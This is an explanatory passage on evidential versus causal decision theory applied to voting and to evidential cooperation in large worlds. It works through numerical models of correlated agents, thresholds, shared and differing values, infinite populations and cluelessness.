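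If her credence in EDT were one in a million, however, it would fall below the cut-off. Hedging by maximising expected value would still lead her to follow EDT if there were about 111,000 perfectly correlated agents (own calculation), and with enough agents, any credence above zero would have the same result. Chi and Aldred think it is fair to call this a Pascal's mugging. They consider the objection valid for someone who is very confident in CDT and takes ECL seriously only because of the wager, and they share the discomfort with betting on philosophical views that one finds absurd.

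They believe such confidence is unjustified, but that depends on how high it is. The wager is a bet on a tiny probability if the confidence is 99.9999%, but not if it is 99%. The higher figure would be hard to justify, since a sizeable minority of the decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey favoured taking one box. Some of them may have reasons other than EDT, but MacAskill and colleagues note that the wager also works for functional decision theory, a newer view on which correlations between decision-makers matter too.

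## Elections and other cases where only a large enough total counts

In the games with twenty or a million players, every additional cooperator is worth the same $2 to you. In an election, one more vote for your candidate achieves a great deal if it changes the result, but nothing if she wins or loses by a wide margin. Elections are also the most familiar case in which one person's choice is weak evidence about the choices of very many others, so CDT and EDT can give you quite different reasons to vote.

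### The chance of casting the deciding vote

On the causal account, your vote matters if it is pivotal, meaning that your candidate wins by a single vote. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) explain in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* that her supporters' votes are then jointly sufficient for her victory, and each is necessary. If she wins by more, she would have won without you.

A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but the stakes may be large enough to make up for that. By one fairly optimistic estimate (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007), a voter in a US swing state has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 330 million people by an average of $100 each, that chance is worth an expected $3,300 to the country as a whole (own calculation). In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) argues on such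 grounds that voting is rational if the average benefit per person is at least twice the individual cost of voting and the chance of casting the deciding vote is high enough.

According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024), nearly everyone who writes about collective action problems assumes that only the causal effects of a contribution count. The paper's main example is an election between Daisy and Donald. Daisy is much the better candidate, and voting would take you a couple of hours. You live in New Jersey, where a forecast based on extensive polling puts Daisy's share of the vote between 56% and 64% and her chance of winning well over 99%. (These were *The Economist*'s figures for Joe Biden in 2020.) Daisy will almost certainly carry the state whatever you do, so under causal decision theory (CDT) you should stay at home.

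### Voting as evidence about other voters

Under EDT, you should ask whether Daisy is more likely to win the national election given that you vote. *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* describes an extreme thought experiment in which forecasters have picked you out of 320 million Americans as the perfect bellwether, and there is a 99% chance that the result depends on whether you turn out. No real voter is such a good indicator, but *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that an ordinary vote in New Jersey is evidence about turnout in swing states, because similar factors influence voters in both places. If each of 10 million potential Daisy voters in swing states is 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote given that you do, you should expect 10,000 more votes for her there (own calculation).

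The argument builds on Lewis's two prisoners, who should each decline the thousand dollars under EDT if the chance that they choose alike is above 0.5005. But the prisoners' problem arises partly because each wants money for himself, and someone who cared equally about both prisoners' money would decline under CDT too. An election is a harder case for CDT, because even a complete altruist in New Jersey has no causal reason to spend two hours voting.

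Others had already used EDT to explain or justify voting. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), argues briefly that it can make voting in a national election rational. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, versions of the prisoner's dilemma are the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts. The political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed an evidential theory of turnout in 1991. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of student notes, describes his analogy of intercepting a colleague on the way to work. If the colleague's preferences are nearly identical to yours, you can find him by asking which route you would take. Similarly, your decision to vote is evidence that members of your political group will vote, and the group is large enough to affect the result.

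The notes also raise a good objection. If you took a route you didn't like, you would have no reason to expect your colleague to do the same. Similarly, someone who wants to abstain but makes herself vote shouldn't expect people like her to overcome their reluctance too. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives evidence that real voters tend to vote like others in the demographic groups they identify with. This evidence has the same problem, because you know your own group before you decide, and EDT considers only how much more you learn by actually voting.

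If the evidential argument persuades you to vote, your vote is mainly evidence about other people it would persuade. In *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote*, a former abstainer recalls the common objection that democracy would collapse if everyone thought that way, and the reply that almost nobody did. Newcomb's problem made the abstainer reconsider, but the reply still has some force under EDT. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* concedes something similar about logical decision theory, which can also favour voting because similar people decide alike. Voting may still be irrational if too few people vote for reasons like yours, or if the election isn't close. But a small fraction of a large electorate can be many people. If the argument would sway only one in 10,000 of those 10 million potential Daisy voters, that is still 1,000 votes.

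### Polls, opponents and contrarians

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives two reasons to think your vote can still tell you something about how others will vote after you have seen the polls. First, the outcome of a US presidential election usually remains uncertain in several states. Second, further information can strengthen a correlation as well as weaken it. For example, you may learn from polls that other voters are weighing the same considerations as you.

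The first reply is stronger than it may seem. A sufficiently precise forecast does limit your influence, just as a precise theory of how civilizations behave would. But in a state with 5 million voters, a turnout forecast with a range of two percentage points leaves 100,000 votes undetermined (own calculation). An influence of a few thousand votes would easily fit within that range, although this doesn't show that you have one.

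Another worry is that your vote could be evidence of higher turnout among opponents as well as supporters. If Daisy's plans for redistribution bring you to the polls, they may also bring out people who oppose them. The paper answers that many collective problems have no organised opposition, and that even in a polarised election the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly.

This is true, but the votes needn't cancel exactly to weaken the argument. If your voting indicates 1,000 more votes for Daisy and 900 more for Donald, her expected gain is only 100. If it indicates 1,100 more for Donald, EDT recommends staying at home, unless the chance that your own vote is pivotal outweighs the expected net loss. The paper accepts this consequence in a footnote, for a case where a minority-group voter's abstention would indicate that even more of Donald's supporters will abstain.

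EDT could even tell someone to vote for Donald to get Daisy elected. Suppose an undecided voter chooses more or less at random and finds that she has always voted for the loser. If her record is a reliable guide, Daisy is more likely to win when this voter chooses Donald. The paper calls this implication odd but unsurprising. In practice, such a record would rarely be convincing, because about one in a thousand people voting at random in ten two-candidate elections would pick the loser every time (own calculation).

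Most people could not be contrarians of this kind. If one of ten people always chooses differently from the other nine, each of those nine chooses the same as eight others and differently from only one. Oesterheld's limit on negative covariances implies the same for larger groups.

### The voter's illusion

There is some evidence that people already reason this way. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose diagnostic acts, which indicate good outcomes without causing them. In their voting experiment, 315 undergraduates each encountered one of two theories about what decides elections.

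Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky* describes an experiment in which participants imagined supporting Party A in a country where each of two parties had 4 million supporters and another 4 million voters were independents. Under one theory, both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. A single vote had the same causal impact under both theories, but only the second theory made a participant's own turnout a possible sign of which party would win. As Quattrone and Tversky had predicted, more participants said they would vote when they read the second theory.

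The "illusion" is a mistake about causation. According to Wikisum, participants who read the second theory were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A. A follower of EDT could vote without believing this, regarding her vote only as a sign of what the others will do.

Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment fits EDT even less well. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people who live long tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that such people tolerate it worse. In the second trial, participants' tolerance changed in the direction they associated with a long life. But if you know you are keeping your arm in the water to get a good result, the result tells you little about your health. EDT doesn't recommend the effort in that case, and the participants' behaviour looks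 more like self-deception.

So the experiments are evidence that diagnostic value influences people, but not that it should. The voting study is limited even as evidence about behaviour, because it asked about a hypothetical election. But if its result holds for real voters, it partly answers the abstainer who thinks almost nobody reasons this way, since many people who have never heard of EDT might respond to the same consideration.

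Whether they are right to do so depends on how informative their own choices are. People generally overestimate how common their own behaviour is, or at least give higher estimates than people who behave differently. Delavande and Manski (2011) found that, in the 2008 presidential election and several statewide elections in 2010, committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percent in how likely they thought each candidate was to win. Wishful thinking could explain much of that gap. But *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites research in which people estimated the prevalence of a response more accurately after considering how they would respond themselves, which suggests that their own responses carry some information.

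### How a threshold changes the calculation

When each additional cooperator is worth the same, the expected value of cooperating depends only on the expected number of links. An election has a threshold, so how the links depend on one another also matters.

Suppose Daisy has a million supporters besides you. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to you, meaning that they vote if you vote and abstain if you abstain. Nobody else's behaviour varies with yours. If you vote, you should expect 1,000 additional votes from the others, whether the links are independent or fully correlated. Suppose you also know how many additional votes Daisy needs from them to win. The table shows her chance of getting that many if you vote.

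| Additional votes needed | Independent links (own calculation) | Full correlation (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | less than 10^(−60,000) | 0.1% |

If Daisy needs 500 votes, independent links are about a thousand times as valuable as fully correlated ones. Under EDT, if her victory is worth $1 billion to the country, your decision to vote is worth nearly $1 billion with independent links but only $1 million with full correlation. Risk aversion doesn't explain the difference, because someone who simply maximises expected value would arrive at the same figures.

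If Daisy needs 50,000 votes, fully correlated links are better for her than independent ones. With independent links, K will be close to 1,000, so she is virtually certain to fall short. She has a chance only if many links occur together. Dependence tends to hurt when the threshold is well below the expected number of links and to help when it is well above.

Some kinds of dependence would help Daisy more than full correlation. Full correlation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing her a million votes from the others, 950,000 more than she needs, and otherwise brings none. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that exactly 50,000 supporters are linked to you and a 98% chance that none are. The expected number is still 1,000, but Daisy's chance of winning is now 2% instead of 0.1%. No arrangement with the same expected number could do better, because by Markov's inequality the chance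 that K reaches a threshold T can't exceed E(K)/T (own calculation).

### When you don't know the threshold

Real voters don't know exactly how many more votes their candidate needs. Suppose every number from 1 to 1,000,000 is equally likely. If K supporters are linked to you, the probability that their votes are enough is K in a million. With independent links, K is about 1,000, so the probability is about 0.1%. With full correlation, there is a 0.1% chance that K is a million, which is certain to be enough, so the probability is again 0.1% (own calculation). Uncertainty about the margin makes the value of the additional votes proportional to their number, so it no longer matters whether the links are independent.

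This also connects the evidential case for voting to the causal one. When all the margins that the linked votes could overcome are about equally likely, each additional vote has the same chance of deciding the election. If your own vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so, and you should expect 1,000 more votes like it if you vote, then Daisy's chance of winning is about 1 in 10,000 higher given that you vote (own calculation). In New Jersey, your own vote adds almost nothing to her chance, but the swing-state votes it is evidence of may add much more.

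If a forecast leaves only a narrow range of margins, it matters again whether the links are independent or correlated. Suppose Daisy needs between 40,000 and 60,000 additional votes. A thousand independent links are practically useless to her, while full correlation still gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough votes.

Ethicists disagree about similar calculations for other collective problems, such as the harm factory farming does to animals. Farms do not raise one chicken fewer each time somebody declines to buy one, so most purchases may make no difference. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* reports that Singer, Parfit, Kagan and others defend contributing because a single contribution has a small chance of triggering a large change. If farms adjust production by 1,000 chickens at a time and one purchase in 1,000 triggers an adjustment, the expected effect of a purchase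 is one chicken (own calculation). Critics, including Nefsky and Budolfson, reply that the chance of triggering a change is often too low for this argument to work. A purchase can be described as having a tiny effect each time or a tiny chance of a large one, which resembles the distinction between graded influence and a chance of a link. As with links, the expected value is the same on both descriptions only if the large effect is big enough to make up for its rarity. EDT gives an individual a further reason to contribute, because her choice may indicate that enough others will contribute to trigger a change, even if her own purchase almost certainly won't trigger one.

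### Whether distant contributions add up

For distant agents, the question is whether their contributions share a threshold, as votes in one election do. Oesterheld defines a condition under which they don't. An agent's values decompose additively if they are a sum with one term for each agent's action:

u(a₁, …, aₙ) = u₁(a₁) + … + uₙ(aₙ)

Here a₁ is the first agent's action and u₁(a₁) is how much that action is worth by the values in question. One agent's contribution then doesn't depend on what the others do.

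Oesterheld introduces the condition because agents who can't communicate have difficulty coordinating. A plan in which each agent relies on the others to play their parts could end in disaster if they don't all arrive at the same plan. If everyone's values decompose additively, so does any weighted sum of them that the agents adopt as a compromise. Each agent can then do what is best by that compromise in its own part of the universe, without guessing what the others are doing.

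He thinks this would be a severe restriction for people on Earth, whose actions constantly interfere with one another. It is more natural for agents in different parts of a large universe, who can't help or hinder one another's efforts. But their values can still make the importance of one contribution depend on the others. His example is someone who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to exist somewhere in the universe, and who doesn't care about further ones.

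If you care only whether a proof is found somewhere, the threshold is one success. In a simple case, the only agents who might find a proof are a million who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to you, and any linked agent would succeed if you chose to work on the problem. Choosing to work on it would then make a proof almost certain if the links were independent, but would give only a 0.1% chance of one if they were fully correlated. But in a universe large enough for ECL, some other civilization has probably already settled the question if it can be settled, in which case the agents linked to you would add nothing you care about, however many there were.

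Oesterheld gives average utilitarianism as a more realistic exception. How much a happy person raises average welfare depends on how many other people exist and how well off they are. Biodiversity may be another exception, since preserving a species might matter less if the same species survives elsewhere. The total view of welfare, by contrast, is additive, because relieving someone's pain adds the same amount whatever happens to anyone else.

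Contributions can add up across the universe even if each one matters only when it pushes a local total past a threshold. For example, a million agents might vote in separate elections on different planets, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result there. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to you, the expected number of elections that the linked agents decide is 0.0001, whether the links are independent or fully correlated (own calculation). If you value each result equally, however the other elections turn out, only this expected number matters.

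For someone who cares about total welfare and counts each additional benefit equally, contributions are plausibly additive when distant agents help different beings in different places. But for someone who is risk-averse and whose utility for saving v lives is √v, the value of one agent's rescue depends on how many lives the others save, even though the rescues don't affect each other.

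## Whether a large total influence changes what one should do

Even if distant contributions add up and your choice is evidence about a great many agents, you may have no reason to cooperate, because some of those agents share your values. If they cooperate, they divert resources from your values to other values. A larger population increases this loss as well as the expected gain from agents with other values.

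### Twenty-one dollars against thirty

Chi and Aldred compare the loss and the gain in a toy model:

- There are a million agents. You and 9,999 others have exactly the same values. The other 990,000 have values that are neutral from your perspective, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
- Each agent can defect, which produces $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth of value divided evenly among all the agents.
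- Your influence is 0.002 on each agent with your values and 0.001 on each of the others.

Since 1% of the agents share your values, those values receive 3 cents of every cooperator's $3. If you defect, your influence should lead about 20 (9,999 × 0.002) other agents with your values to contribute $1 each to those values. If you cooperate, the same 20 contribute only 3 cents each, but so do 990 (990,000 × 0.001) agents with other values.

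| Who contributes to your values | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Influenced agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Influenced agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

EDT therefore recommends cooperating. CDT considers only your own contribution, which is 97 cents larger if you defect.

The totals leave out what your values receive regardless of your choice. If influence is the probability that another agent is linked to you, the amounts in the table come from you and the agents linked to you. If influence is instead a matter of degree, the two totals are harder to interpret, but the difference between them is still about $9 (own calculation).

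### How much influence on other values is enough

By cooperating, each linked agent with your values gives them 97 cents less than by defecting. Each linked agent with other values gives yours 3 cents more. In a population so large that your own 97 cents hardly matter, but with the same proportions, cooperating is better when

990,000 × (influence on other values) × $0.03 > 10,000 × (influence on your values) × $0.97

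Here "influence on other values" means your influence on each agent who holds them. Rearranging shows that for cooperating to be better, this influence must be more than 9,700/29,700, or about a third, of your influence on each agent who shares your values (own calculation). In the model it is half, so cooperating is better.

The threshold is about a third because a cooperator produces three times as much value as a defector. If cooperating produced $10, your influence on agents with other values would need to be only about a tenth as strong. If it produced $1.50, your influence would need to be about two thirds as strong (own calculation).

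Chi and Aldred expect the gains from cooperation to be large. Agents may have little left to achieve at home, as in Oesterheld's example of suffering and art. Agents with a lot of empty space and agents with dense energy sources may each be better at producing what the other wants. Some outcomes also satisfy several sets of values at once. For example, people who win a team sport with their closest friends experience both achievement and friendship. However, they also mention an argument against expecting much from differences in what agents can produce. An agent's environment shapes its values, so agents may tend to be best at producing what they already want.

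Cooperators must also know how to help each other. If agents with other values achieve only half of what they intend for your values, you can expect about $15 from cooperating, less than the $21 from defecting (own calculation).

### When the absolute amount matters

According to Chi and Aldred, the strength of your influence on each agent doesn't matter in a large enough population if the ratio stays the same, but it does matter in smaller populations, where your own dollar is a significant part of the total. The table shows their model's results with weaker influence.

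| Influence on agents with your values | Influence on agents with other values | Total if you defect (own calculation) | Total if you cooperate (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |

If both influences are divided by 10, cooperating is better by only 6 cents. If they are divided by 100, defecting is much better, because cooperating means giving up 97 cents for an expected gain of about 10 cents from everyone else. But with 100 million agents in the same proportions, the influences divided by 100 would again yield about $21 for defecting and $30 for cooperating.

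So a large population helps by making your own sacrifice negligible. Beyond that point, adding more agents in the same proportions can't make a bad ratio good. The million-player game was different because each player cared only about her own money. Other players' cooperation cost you nothing, so adding players always strengthened the case for cooperating.

### What the model leaves out

Chi and Aldred point out several limits, one of which is that an agent's situation may be too different from yours for your choices to be linked. In their example, members of a group that makes up a very small fraction of the population would do better to defect. This is because others' cooperation helps a set of values in proportion to the number of agents who hold them, and the model does not include this effect.

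They are right that some groups should defect, but the reason is how few members those groups have, not how small a fraction of the population they are. If everyone cooperated, even the smallest group would receive $3 per member instead of $1. With the influences in the model, a group needs about 1,000 members before its members should cooperate, roughly regardless of the size of the rest of the population (own calculation). In a large enough universe, even a tiny fraction of agents can easily number more than 1,000.

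If more than about 311,000 of the 990,000 agents with other values belonged to groups below that size and defected regardless of your choice, you should defect too (own calculation).

The model also gives an odd result when your values are common. If more than a third of all agents share them, more than $1 of a cooperator's $3 benefits your values, so cooperating is better even under CDT. Chi and Aldred think this result fits some situations but not others. They also suspect that agents can do more for one another when their values are more diverse. In some models, this effect is strong enough to reverse whether having more agents with your values favours cooperating or defecting.

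### Whether you mostly influence agents who share your values

The sceptics' main doubt concerns the ratio. DiGiovanni thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He extends his doubts about ECL from humans to early AIs and probably to advanced superintelligences. In Chi and Aldred's model, defecting is better only if the correlation with agents who share one's values is about three times as strong as the correlation with those who don't.

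Reaching that figure would not take many close copies. If 20 of the 9,999 others with your values are exact copies of you, your average influence on agents with your values doubles to about 0.004, while your influence on the rest stays at 0.001. Defecting then yields about $41 and cooperating about $31 (own calculation). In a universe a thousand times larger, you would expect a thousand times as many copies, so the ratio would be just as bad.

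Jim Buhler argues that similar origins both link agents and give them shared values. He concedes in a footnote that if the total number of agents is enormous, the potential gains could be fairly large even if very few of those linked to you have other values. He also suspects there are counterarguments he hasn't considered. One is that, in the model, a larger population increases the losses from cooperating by the same proportion as the gains.

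Chi and Aldred call the ratio "highly contested" and take no joint position on it, though Chi personally thinks it is high enough to make cooperating worthwhile. They report that some people think it is enough for two agents to follow the same formal decision theory. On that view, the only evidence needed is that humans with different values seem to agree about decision theory. But humans share much of their origins, so this is weak evidence about agents that arose separately. Their agreement also doesn't rule out a much stronger influence on people who share your values as well as your decision theory.

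Chi and Aldred raise another problem, which affects both groups. If you give to charity out of kindness, your choice may be evidence that others do the same. But if you give because you expect your choice to be evidence about others, you are reasoning differently from people who never consider such evidence. You can therefore deliberately use your influence only on agents who also reason about it. If this limit reduces your influence on both groups in the same proportion, the ratio doesn't change. The limit would favour defecting only if it made both influences so weak that your own sacrifice mattered again, or if agents with other values were less likely to reason this way.

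Cooperating can be worthwhile even when the ratio is low. If your influence is ten times stronger on agents with your values, cooperating in the model is worthwhile when it produces more than about $9 for every $1 that defecting would produce (own calculation). You could therefore take only the best opportunities to help other values. A sceptic who claims that ECL should never change what you do must also argue that such opportunities are too rare or too hard to recognise.

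In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more weight ECL gives to projects that benefit many sets of values, compared with projects that mainly benefit our own. His tentative answer is something like 1.5 to 10 times more if we cooperate with distant evolved aliens, and not much more than that if we also cooperate with distant misaligned AIs. An increase of 1.5 times would change only close decisions, but one of 10 times could change a person's priorities.

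### What you need to know about the others

Buhler accepts that people should follow ECL in theory, but denies that it should change what they do in practice. He thinks it should do so only if they are linked to agents with different values, know roughly what those values are and how common each is, and know how to serve the resulting compromise better than they would by pursuing their own goals. He concentrates on the requirement to know the values.

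Buhler rejects the obvious way to estimate the values of agents linked to you, which is to assume they are typical of agents who accept this kind of cooperation. He rejects it even for linked agents whose values differ from yours. Only certain histories lead an agent to be linked to you, and he would find it very surprising if those histories were equally likely to produce every set of values. Tracing those histories would take incredibly accurate simulations, which would probably use more resources than you could gain. He concludes that someone who tries to help such agents is more likely to be a "sucker" than to benefit from trade.

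Chi and Aldred think that broad guesses are enough. Agents who consider ECL probably want more resources and more opportunities to trade. They are also more likely to care about happiness and suffering than about the traditional family, which is specific to Earth. Chi and Aldred's main practical conclusion is that if humans build very advanced AI systems, it may be important to make those systems cooperative towards other values. This could benefit many different agents without anyone first finding out who they are.

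Buhler's worry also needs qualifying, because you benefit when linked agents promote your values, whether or not your own help reaches any of them. Your mistakes matter to you mainly as evidence that they make similar ones. If agents everywhere misjudge what others want, they will serve your values badly too. Chi and Aldred note that you can't avoid this by cooperating only with agents who know how to help you, because they are then more likely to cooperate with you only if you know how to help them.

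Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. The agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, and they must settle on a compromise without communicating.

Whether helping is worthwhile depends on each side's beliefs. Suppose you can give up $1 to provide $4 for another set of values, and you think there is a probability q that a linked agent with those values can do the same for you. Helping has an expected gain of 4q − 1 dollars, which is positive only if q is above 25%. The other agent faces the same question about you, so if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that you exist and are linked to it, it has no reason to help, however confident you are that it exists (own calculation).

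The agents must also weigh the different values in compatible ways. Suppose each of two linked agents can give up 3 units of its own values to produce 4 units of the other's. If both count all units equally, both help and each gains 1 unit. If both count their own units double, they compare a loss of 6 with a gain of 4 and refuse, so neither gains (own calculation). Equal weights are an obvious choice in this example because the units are comparable. The right weights are much less obvious when comparing works of art with years of pain prevented, and distant agents must arrive at similar weights independently.

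Treutlein lists two further problems in his announcement of the model, *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. One is determining when a stable division of the gains exists. In bargaining theory, a division is stable if no subgroup could do better by making a separate deal. Suppose three agents can produce $100 together, but any two of them can produce $90 without the third. A stable division would have to give every pair at least $90, which requires a total of at least $135. The three have only $100, so some pair will always prefer a separate deal. If the three could produce $150 together, giving each $50 would be stable (own calculation).

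The other problem is how to model what agents would do without ECL. You gain from influencing other agents only if they would otherwise have done something worse by your values. If most of them already help others generously for ordinary moral reasons, your cooperation is evidence of only slightly more help than they would have given anyway.

### Whether cooperating could make others defect

So far, your influence has been positive for both groups. Oesterheld's argument that it can't be very negative for the average agent depends on a short piece of mathematics. Score each of n agents, including you, 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the agents' variances plus the sum of the covariances between them:

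variance of total = sum of variances + sum of covariances

The variance of the agents' total score can't be negative, so the covariances between their scores, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least minus the sum of the individual variances. A score that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the sum of the covariances is at least −n/4. There are n(n − 1) covariances, so their average is at least −1/(4(n − 1)). Each agent has n − 1 of them, so the average agent's sum is at least −1/4. A single covariance can be as high as 1/4, so an agent's sum can be as high as (n − 1)/4.

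The covariance between your choice and another agent's is your influence on that agent multiplied by the variance of your choice. If everyone in a group of n agents is as likely to cooperate as to defect, that variance is 1/4, and the average agent's total influence on the others lies between −1 and n − 1 (own calculation). In a group of a million, one agent's cooperation can therefore indicate up to 999,999 more cooperators among the others, but on average no more than one fewer. It indicates one fewer if you know that exactly half the group cooperates, because there are then 499,999 other cooperators if you cooperate and 500,000 if you defect.

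A large minority can still have a strongly negative total influence. Suppose 400,000 agents always choose alike, and the other 600,000 always make the opposite choice. Each agent in the smaller group has a total influence of 399,999 − 600,000, or −200,001. Each agent in the larger group has a total influence of +199,999. The average is positive, as Oesterheld's limit allows, but 40% of the agents would be wrong to take their own cooperation as a sign of more cooperation overall (own calculation).

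The limit is even less helpful for ECL, because it applies to your total influence on everyone. Suppose two groups of 500,000 agents have different values, and each group always does the opposite of the other. Every agent's total influence is then −1, but its influence on the agents with other values is −500,000 (own calculation). If you cooperated, everyone with your values would help the other group, and the other group would do nothing for you.

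Chi and Aldred find it implausible that many agents would do the opposite of what you do, and nobody has suggested a convincing reason why agents with other values would. Oesterheld observes that when one agent cooperates, we expect more cooperation elsewhere, which is also a reason to expect a positive influence on agents with other values. This is evidence about how agents probably behave, which the mathematical limit alone can't provide.

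Your influence could also be harmful without being negative. If you cooperate, linked agents may help others whose values are directly opposed to yours. Chi and Aldred argue that if you refrained from cooperating whenever more cooperation across the universe would be bad for your values, linked agents would adopt the same rule and apply it to their own values. Agents with values opposed to yours would then keep cooperating, because cooperation would be good for them.

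For example, suppose that general cooperation benefits your values by 10 but also helps opposing values, which harms yours by 15, for a net loss of 5. If you and the agents like you withdraw while your opponents continue to cooperate with others, you lose the benefit of 10 and still suffer the harm of 15 (own calculation). Chi and Aldred therefore recommend judging whether cooperation is good from a standpoint that doesn't favour your own values. This reasoning assumes that your choice is linked to your opponents' choice of a rule. If it were linked directly to whether they cooperate, they would withdraw too if you did, and you would avoid the harm.

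### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite and the model's proportions hold throughout, you are linked to infinitely many agents who share your values and infinitely many who don't. The total benefit to your values is then infinite whether you defect or cooperate, so you can't compare the two choices by subtracting one total from the other.

The problem also remains if the universe may be finite, because any probability above zero that it is infinite makes both expected totals infinite. Chi and Aldred consider an infinite universe very plausible. They cite an analysis by Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk that puts the probability that space is exactly flat, and therefore infinite, at 98.6% or 46.2%, depending on the initial assumptions. Aldred calls these results contentious. A reader of the explainer objects that every measurement has limited precision and that we can observe only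 part of the universe, so no evidence could show that the whole is infinite.

A natural way to compare the choices is to average over larger and larger regions of space. For every million agents, cooperating gives your values about $10.30 more than defecting (own calculation). The condition that your influence on other values must be about a third as strong as your influence on your own still applies. Your own sacrifice disappears from the average, since one agent's 97 cents make no difference to an infinite population. For the same reason, a follower of CDT who judged outcomes by this average would find that nothing she did mattered.

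The average is hard to use because it depends on the order in which you count the agents. Each linked agent who shares your values costs those values 97 cents by cooperating, and each linked agent with other values brings yours 3 cents. If you count 33 gains for every loss, you gain 2 cents each round, and the total gain grows without limit. If you count 32 gains for every loss, you lose 1 cent each round, and the total loss grows without limit. With infinitely many agents of both kinds, either order eventually includes everyone (own calculation). Counting outwards from where you are seems natural within one continuous space, but separate bubble universes and quantum branches have no obvious order.

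MacAskill and colleagues, who argue for hedging between EDT and CDT, conclude that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports their wager.

This may be easier to accept for the wager than for ECL. In the wager's main example, each linked agent who takes only box B can expect to save more people, so under EDT you can expect improvements wherever such agents make that choice, with no losses elsewhere to subtract. In ECL, linked agents with your values serve them less well when they cooperate, and you have to weigh this loss against the gains from other agents. Recognising that infinitely many improvements are good is therefore not enough to settle whether to cooperate. You also need a way to compare infinitely many gains with infinitely many losses, and the result may depend on the order in which you count them, which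 nobody has shown how to choose correctly.

### Effects you can't predict

Your cooperating may also be evidence of things unrelated to the intended trade. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that your choice could in principle be evidence about any kind of event, not only what other agents do. The agents linked to you will also act in circumstances you know nothing about, and their actions will have further consequences. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that we can't tell whether the unforeseen effects of an act are good or bad overall.

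Large numbers help only if the unforeseen effects are independent. In the model, you expect about 1,000 linked agents. Suppose each one's cooperation also has a side effect that is equally likely to be 10 cents good or bad by your values. If these effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about $3, which is small compared with the $9 advantage of cooperating. If they all go in the same direction, they add or subtract about $100. The expected effect is still zero if both directions are equally likely, but a 55% chance of a loss would mean an expected loss of about $10, enough to make defecting better (own calculation). To decide whether to cooperate, you would need to distinguish a 50% chance from a 55% chance for effects you will never observe.

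Buhler quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that efforts at multiverse-wide cooperation based on our current understanding will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them is right. This uncertainty doesn't favour defecting either, because defecting is evidence about the same distant events. If you can't tell whether cooperating makes them better or worse, you can't tell whether defecting does.
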